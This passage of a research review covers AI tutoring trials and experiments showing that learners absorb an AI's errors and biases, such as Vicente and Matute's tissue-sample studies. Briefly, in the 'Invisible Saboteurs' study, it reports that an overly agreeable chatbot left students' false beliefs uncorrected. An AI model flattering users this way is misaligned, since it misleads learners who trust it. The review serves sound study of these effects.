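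5. If they produce the right answer without guidance, ask them to explain it.

The teachers had also supplied the correct solution, so the model did not have to work it out, which protected pupils from most of its mistakes. The ban on full solutions made copying difficult, and pupils seem to have adapted. By the fourth session, their most common opening message was an attempted answer, and they spent 13% more time with this tutor than others did with the ordinary chatbot.

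The researchers made both changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Testing a third chatbot that had the correct solutions but was allowed to reveal them would have separated the two effects. The regression suggests that giving the chatbot the solutions alone would have removed less than half of the harm.

Hints also worked better than answers in the trial with chess-club students, who improved more when they could not ask for the best move. But in Turkey, pupils with the hint-giving tutor more than doubled their practice scores and still did only as well in the exam as pupils with the textbook. Perhaps the hints left pupils too little thinking to do, or the exam came too soon after the practice to show a benefit.

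### Pupils' own estimates

In a short survey after each exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse than the control group, although they had done worse. Those who had used the hint-giving tutor thought they had done better than the control group, but they had not.

The survey also asked how many minutes of exam time pupils would give up for AI help. Users of the ordinary chatbot offered about two minutes more than the control group, and users of the hint-giving tutor offered nearly four minutes more. A school that relied on pupils' opinions would have kept both chatbots. Novice counsellors made a similar misjudgement, growing more confident while their measured empathy fell.

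### How a wrong step can last

Some tutoring mistakes do more harm than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of AI feedback on statistics exams, distinguishes errors that students can easily spot from explanations that are convincing but wrong. If the feedback rejects an answer of €0.30 because the expected answer was 30 cents, most students will see that they were right. But a convincing wrong explanation can teach a student something false without anyone noticing.

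The parallel-line problem shows how. Suppose that a chatbot made the mistake that the Turkish teachers expected from pupils:

1. It explains that the slope of a line is the number in front of x, so the slope of 2x − 3y + 5 = 0 is 2.
2. It adds, correctly, that parallel lines have equal slopes.
3. It writes the new line as y − 3 = 2(x + 2), which simplifies to y = 2x + 7.
4. The pupil checks that this line passes through (−2, 3). Since 2 × (−2) + 7 = 3, it does.

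The answer is wrong. Rearranging the original equation gives y = (2/3)x + 5/3, so the slope is 2/3 and the new line is y = (2/3)x + 13/3. The pupil's check couldn't reveal the error because it tested only the point, not the slope.

The false rule is hard to unlearn because it often works. It is correct for every equation that starts with "y =", the kind pupils meet first. It even gives the right slope for 4x − y + 1 = 0, which is 4, but for 4x + 2y − 1 = 0 it gives 4 instead of −2. A pupil could get several problems right before the rule failed, and then blame the mistake on carelessness.

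By contrast, if the chatbot had found the right slope but added 3 and 4/3 to get 14/3, the pupil would have lost a mark but learned nothing false about lines. A conscientious pupil who studies the chatbot's explanation picks up the wrong rule, while one who copies y = 2x + 7 without reading the explanation misses the practice but doesn't learn the rule. Such copying may be one reason why the chatbot's wrong methods had so little visible effect in the Turkish exam.

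### Experiments with planted errors

Li, Song and colleagues tested whether learners notice a chatbot's mistakes in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025). They built a chatbot for introductory statistics and deliberately put specific factual errors in its answers. Stevens News reports the main figures in *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, could check the chatbot's answers against an online textbook and search engines. They could report a problem using a button under every answer, and they earned a small bonus for doing so.

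Even so, learners had on average only about a 15% chance of correctly reporting an error. Learners whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. People with less prior knowledge of statistics had larger drops. Some learners checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which does not help someone who knows nothing about the subject.

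These percentages probably overstate how much false knowledge people retained. Learners could consult the chatbot while working on the practice problems, so some may have copied a wrong answer without believing it for long. The study was also quasi-experimental, without full random assignment.

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners working on twelve mathematics problems to receive either no feedback or feedback from a language model, with errors in none, half or all of the messages. Learners improved significantly more than the no-feedback group both when the feedback was always right and when it was always wrong. Those whose feedback was always wrong were also more confused and spent longer on the task. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed something was wrong and thought harder as a result.

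The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Someone who gets twelve pieces of bad feedback in a row has good reason to stop trusting the source. An occasional error among sound answers is more dangerous and closer to what a real chatbot produces. Consistent with this, Steinbach and colleagues report no significant learning gain in the group with errors in half the feedback. Prior knowledge offered some protection in both studies. In one, it made learners better at recognising inaccurate feedback, and in the other, it reduced the drop in practice scores.

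Warning learners that a chatbot may be wrong helps only partly. A later study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed, probably because a warning on every answer doesn't help learners tell which ones to doubt. Shorter answers made errors in logic easier to spot.

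A chatbot can also leave a misconception in place by agreeing with it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 students used two chatbots, one designed to be more agreeable than the other, to find faults in machine-learning models. Students corrected fewer of their false beliefs with the more agreeable chatbot. They rated the two equally helpful, and 71% said they had noticed no difference.

### Trials in which AI tutoring helped

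Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes how Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues at the university compared an AI tutor with well-taught physics classes. In one week, half of 194 students took a lesson at home with the AI tutor while the other half worked in groups in class under an instructor. The next week they swapped. Students scored an average of 4.4 after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, and they learned about twice as much with the AI tutor.

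The Harvard tutor was more like the hint-giving tutor in Turkey than the ordinary chatbot, because the lecturers had written instructions for each lesson and planned the order of the material. The comparison was also different, since the class had to move at one speed while students at home could set their own pace. Some of the benefit may have come from that freedom, which good worksheets could also offer.

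Li recommends keeping chatbots away from students who are meeting a concept for the first time, because these students can't spot a chatbot's errors. The Harvard researchers recommend AI tutoring for introducing new concepts. The disagreement is mostly about accuracy, because Li's chatbot had errors built in, while Harvard's drew on material the lecturers had checked.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the mathematics platform Eedi, describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. Pupils who answered a question wrongly received either a prewritten hint or an online chat with a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. Human tutors were responsible for the accuracy of LearnLM's messages and could edit them before pupils saw them. They approved 76% of the messages with trivial changes or none.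 They most often intervened to adjust the pace, because pupils lost patience when asked one question after another.

On the first question of the next topic, 66.2% of pupils who had chatted with LearnLM answered correctly, compared with 60.7% of those helped by a human tutor and 56.2% of those given a hint. The advantage over human tutors could be due to chance, but the advantage over hints almost certainly was not. Because a person supervised every message, the trial provides little evidence of what LearnLM would do alone.

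Two other studies compared AI with human teaching. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems, and those given hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with less than 2% for those without help. The title's claim of equivalence rests only on finding no significant difference from human-written hints. *StudentBench* (2026) used a stricter test and found that AI and human tutors produced equal gains, within a set margin of 0.25 standard deviations, on questions from the GRE, an entrance test for graduate schools.

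The most convincing positive result for everyday teaching comes from *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026). Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and the researchers compared each class's change in results from earlier years with the change in control classes. Scores on assessments that students could not complete with AI, typically supervised paper exams, rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59).

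### Tutors that students ignored or leaned on

A tutor that withholds answers does not help pupils who ignore it. *One Click Away* describes a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where pupils who needed extra help with mathematics used the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The developers had set Khanmigo to coach pupils rather than give them answers. Barshay (2026) reports in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that access to Khanmigo did not improve results beyond those of Khan Academy practice alone.

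A tutor that steps in without being asked may do better. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), a tutor built into the feedback responded to mistakes with questions, and learners resolved 64% of their errors with its help. The tutor improved the skills that learners had practised, although the researchers had expected no benefit. Adding a personalised explanation to the standard one made no detectable difference.

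The largest reported harm comes from a university study, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, which covers 2,379 American undergraduates. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course website by 0.90 standard deviations. This suggests that students with a tutor may take less part in the rest of the course, which is a different cause of harm from copying answers or absorbing mistakes. The trial across 19 universities, where the instructors had designed the AI tools themselves, found nearly the opposite result.

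Hints don't always teach better than answers. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which unrestricted AI tutoring raised scores on an unaided exam by 0.34 standard deviations, while restricted access raised them by 0.13, which was not statistically significant. Incentives can't fully explain why this result differs from that of the Turkish pupils. The exam carried a reward, which gave learners a reason to use the AI to understand the material, but the Turkish pupils also had an incentive because their exams counted towards their grades.

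### Unaided tests after a delay

The trials measured different things at different times, which explains some of their disagreement.

| Trial | Compared with | Test | Effect of AI tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, ordinary chatbot | Textbook practice | Exam in the same session | 5.4 points lower out of 100 |
| Turkey, hint-giving tutor | Textbook practice | Exam in the same session | No clear difference |
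| Harvard physics | Class with an instructor | Test after each lesson | 4.4 against 3.6 |
| British schools | Human tutor online | First question on the next topic | 5.5 percentage points higher, uncertain |
| 19 universities | Control classes | Mostly supervised exams on paper | 0.32 standard deviations higher |
| US undergraduates | Sections without the tutor | Final course grades | 0.37 standard deviations lower |

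Bastani's exam and the Harvard tests measured what students could do soon after a lesson. They didn't measure whether the Turkish pupils caught up after a week of homework or whether the Harvard students kept their lead. The university exams are better evidence of lasting knowledge because they cover a whole course rather than one practice session. Final grades also cover a whole course, but they may include coursework that students did with help.

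Few studies test retention after a fixed delay. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention* found that medical students remembered more a week and a month after AI-assisted study than after traditional study. But every student used the two methods in the same order and on different topics, so the topics or the order could explain the result.

The evidence on longer periods is only indirect. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of answers from a commercial learning website, covering nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. It concludes that students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve and learned less from them. The study did not randomly assign students to use AI, so this conclusion depends on comparing types of problem. It also describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people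 who had used AI gave up sooner on later tasks without it.

In November 2026, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (AI Hub for Education, 2026), a Stanford review, counted 52 studies that could establish cause and effect, up from 20 in March. The March edition (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found that AI improved students' performance while they could use it, but that effects were mixed once they worked alone.

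### What more accurate models change

GPT-4's 51% is out of date, as current models rarely get a school mathematics problem wrong. In the British trial of 2025, the supervising tutors found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages from LearnLM, although the model had an explanation of each pupil's mistake to work from.

Greater accuracy removes most of the risk that pupils will learn a false rule from a worked solution. It does less to stop a chatbot from agreeing with a pupil's own false rule, since a model that can produce the right answer may still not correct the pupil. It does nothing to stop copying. According to the regression from Turkey, an ordinary chatbot that was never wrong would have raised practice scores by about 36 points, as much as the hint-giving tutor did, so practice marks alone would not have shown a teacher any difference between the two groups. Exam scores would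 still have fallen by an estimated 3.5 points, though the margin of error includes no loss.

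## Experiments on whether people keep an AI's errors after it is gone

The Turkish school experiment could not establish whether pupils had absorbed the chatbot's mistakes in mathematics or had missed practice. Psychologists have tested for absorbed mistakes more directly by giving people advice that contains one known error, taking the advice away, and looking for the same error in their own answers. People do repeat the error, at least for the next few minutes. Nobody appears to have checked whether they still make it the next day.

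### The tissue-sample experiments

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments in which people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture was a square of 2,500 dark and light cells, and the share of dark cells was 20, 30, 40, 60, 70 or 80%. A sample was positive if most of its cells were dark and negative if most were light. Half the participants learned the reverse rule, and the AI's error was reversed to match. Everyone first practised on 12 samples.

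In the first two experiments, the assisted group then classified 60 samples, each with a label above it that supposedly came from an AI. The labels were correct for 50 samples, but all ten samples with 40% dark cells were wrongly labeled positive. The researchers kept these ten out of the opening samples so that people would come to trust the advice.

The first experiment, with 169 psychology students, tested only whether people followed the advice. Students who received the advice misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten critical samples, compared with 0.7 for students who worked alone.

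The second experiment, with 199 online volunteers, added 25 samples that everyone classified alone. While the advice was on the screen, the assisted group misclassified 35% of the critical samples, compared with 6% for the unassisted group. Once the advice was gone, the assisted group's error rate fell by about half, to 18%, but was still higher than the unassisted group's 5%.

In the third experiment, 197 volunteers classified 40 samples with the AI's advice and 40 without it, and half of them started with the advice. That half made errors on 37% of the critical samples with the advice and on 33% afterwards. The other half, who started alone after only 12 practice samples, made errors on only 7% before they saw any advice. Working with the AI therefore produced negative transfer in the strict sense, though the "real task" was only the same invented task without the labels. The errors may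 have persisted more than in the second experiment because a quarter of the AI's advice was wrong, instead of a sixth.

Vicente and Matute write that biased advice can influence behaviour "in the long term", but their experiments can't support this because the unaided samples came straight after the assisted ones. A later version of the task, with 60 assisted and 25 unaided samples, took about 15 minutes.

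The averages probably also combine two kinds of people. In the third experiment, the standard deviation of the unaided error rate was 38 percentage points, larger than the average, so some volunteers must have adopted the error almost completely while many ignored it. Noticing that the AI made mistakes was not enough protection, since 81% of people in that experiment said they had spotted some.

### Why a systematic error is easier to learn

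The table shows the advice a participant would see on ten samples of each kind. The last column is an invented example of an AI that is wrong just as often, but at random.

| Dark cells | Correct answer | Advice with the systematic error | Advice with ten random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Positive | 10 positive | 8 positive, 2 negative |
| 70% | Positive | 10 positive | 9 positive, 1 negative |
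| 60% | Positive | 10 positive | 8 positive, 2 negative |
| 40% | Negative | 10 positive | 2 positive, 8 negative |
| 30% | Negative | 10 negative | 1 positive, 9 negative |
| 20% | Negative | 10 negative | 2 positive, 8 negative |

All 60 pieces of systematic advice fit one simple rule, which is to call a sample positive if more than about 35% of its cells are dark. A participant can learn this by moving the dividing line from 50% to 35% instead of memorising ten exceptions. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), which proposes a framework for studying the after-effects of working with AI, also describes the error as a shifted threshold. No dividing line fits all the random advice. The correct line, at 50%, matches 50 of the 60 random labels and the line at 35% matches 44, so a participant who looked for a rule would end up with the correct one.

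The shifted rule also implies an answer for samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct answer and which the AI had never labelled. The unaided phase included five of these. In the third experiment, people who had already received the advice called an average of 3.7 of them positive, compared with 2.7 for those who had not.

People misclassified only 1% to 2% of the samples with 60% dark cells, although these are just as close to the dividing line. This is evidence against the idea that they had got used to reading the labels and needed time to start looking carefully again, because carelessness should have caused errors on these samples too.

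None of the tissue experiments tried random errors. Glickman and Sharot (2024) did so with a different task in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They had 120 people estimate what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. One algorithm's estimates were about 25 points too high on average. Another was wrong by the same average amount, but in both directions. People's own estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high with the first algorithm and did not shift significantly with the second.

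### Repetitions, and a test with medical students

Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, gave the task to 86 first- or third-year medical students. They found a larger lasting effect than in the second experiment of 2023, although medical students might be expected to take a diagnosis more seriously than online volunteers do. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, then repeated the task with online volunteers, some of whom received no warning about the AI. The table gives error rates on the critical samples.

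| Experiment | Participants | With advice | Alone afterwards | People who had received no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, second | 199 volunteers | 35% | 18% | 5–6% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, third | 197 volunteers | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| Vicente and colleagues, 2025 | 86 medical students | 35% | 26% | 1% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026, third | 162 volunteers | 35% | 24% | 4–6% |

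*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* points out that the statistical tests on the medical students treated every classification as independent, although each student made dozens. The main result, a gap of 25 points, would probably hold under a better test, since it would still be more than four standard errors if the students varied as much as the volunteers in the third experiment of 2023. The study's other finding is less certain: students who had worked with the AI made slightly fewer errors on the remaining samples afterwards, close to 0% compared with 2%. Vicente and colleagues interpret this as a modest gain in skill from accurate advice.

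The results agree well, but Matute is a co-author of every study in the table, and all of them used the same kind of pictures. No other laboratory appears to have published an attempt to replicate the task by December 2026. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* confirmed in a larger second sample that biased advice can strengthen or reverse people's gender stereotypes, but people made those judgements while they could see the advice.

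Some evidence from outside the laboratory, however, suggests that people do not absorb AI errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of human forecasters with those of language models. The correlation between them fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT appeared to −0.28 afterward, when it should have risen if people were absorbing the models' errors. This evidence is weak because the mix of forecasting questions may also have changed. The high correlation before ChatGPT suggests that the models had picked up their biases from people.

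No experiment seems to have had qualified professionals work with an AI and then without it. The closest is a 2024 case study by Kwong and colleagues, which Vicente and Matute describe. A group of clinicians who repeatedly saw a model's predictions about a kidney condition in children changed how they made their own decisions, apparently without meaning to. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out what the model relied on. A single case without a comparison group can't rule out other reasons for the change.

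### A bias that passed from people to an AI and back

In the tissue experiments, the researchers invented the AI's error. In the main experiment by Glickman and Sharot, it came from people:

1. Fifty people saw 100 groups of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time.
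2. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. On new groups of faces, again half of them sadder, it answered "sad" 65% of the time.
3. Fifty new people judged faces alone, answering "sad" 50% of the time. They then judged 300 more groups. After each answer they saw the network's and could change their own.

The network exaggerated the bias because this helped it to predict people's inconsistent answers. Suppose the faces gave no clue to people's answers. A network that always answered "sad" would match 53% of them, while one that answered "sad" at random 53% of the time would match only 0.53² + 0.47², or 50.2%. The network did answer "sad" every time when the researchers trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "sad". It did not exaggerate the bias when they trained it on accurate labels with the same small bias.

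The people in the third step became more biased as they went on, even in the answers they gave before seeing the network's. To find out why, the researchers repeated this step with other people's answers instead of the network's and with false descriptions of where the answers came from. Each version had 50 participants.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "Sad" answers, first block | "Sad" answers, last block |
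|---|---|---|---|
| Network | An AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Network | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | An AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | A person | No significant change | No significant change |

Both the answers participants saw and whether those answers were labeled as coming from an AI or a person affected how often participants changed their own. They did so in 33% of disagreements when they knew the other answer came from an AI, but in only 11% when they knew it came from a person.

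The comparison is weaker evidence against AI than it seems, because the people who supplied the human answers had little bias to pass on. They had learned from the first group and answered "sad" only 55% of the time. The second row of the table suggests that a strongly biased person would have influenced participants too. The researchers also did not train a second network on the third group's answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing with more rounds.

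This experiment also did not take the AI away, but another one did. It used images of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text. White men made up 85% of the images. Participants had to pick the person most likely to be a financial manager from six photographs. They chose a white man 32% of the time before seeing the images and 38% immediately afterwards. A group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

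### How far this resembles training

Participants in the tissue experiments knew the correct rule before they saw any advice and could apply it almost perfectly. A real trainee is still learning the rule and so is less able to recognize wrong advice. For this reason, Vicente and colleagues expect more harm in complex tasks. That is plausible but untested, and the pattern in the AI's errors might also be too hard to notice in a complex task for anyone to pick it up.

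The instructions presented the AI as an aid for doctors, and nobody told the students to learn from it, although Vicente and colleagues call it a "mentor". People who expect to be taught may copy more faithfully, but a teacher also gives reasons that a learner can check, and these labels came without reasons. The disease was fictitious, so mistakes harmed no patients. A trainee might be more careful with real patients, but would also use the same system for months instead of a few minutes.

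### Attempts to reduce the effect

People in Glickman and Sharot's experiments picked up the AI's bias even though they always answered before seeing its advice. Answering first may still have weakened the bias, but nobody compared answering before and after the advice in the same task. Working alone first did not help either. In the third experiment of 2023, people who had first classified 40 samples alone followed the wrong advice 37% of the time, as often as those who had it from the start.

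Warnings had mixed results in the three experiments of 2026. The first involved 175 students. When they later worked alone, those who had read that 20% of the advice was wrong made errors on 7% of the critical samples, compared with 13% for those who had read the equivalent statement that 80% was correct and 19% for those who had read neither. By that stage, the differences were not statistically significant.

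In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased seemed to halve the later errors, from about 28% to 14%. In the third, people who were warned made errors on 15% of the samples, people who were not warned on 24%, and people who had never had advice on 6%. The warned group did not differ significantly from either of the others. Vicente and Matute conclude that warnings reduce the inheritance of bias. The results of all three experiments are in that direction, but only the second provides much support. In the first two experiments, warnings also made no significant difference to how people classified samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

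A more accurate AI also helps because people learn from good advice. In the moving-dots task, an algorithm that was always right reduced the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

None of these experiments tested telling learners the right answer, which is what most teachers would try first. The medical students received no feedback on any of the 85 samples. Feedback would have shown anyone who had moved the dividing line to 35% that they were wrong on every sample with 40% dark cells, giving them a clear reason to move it back.
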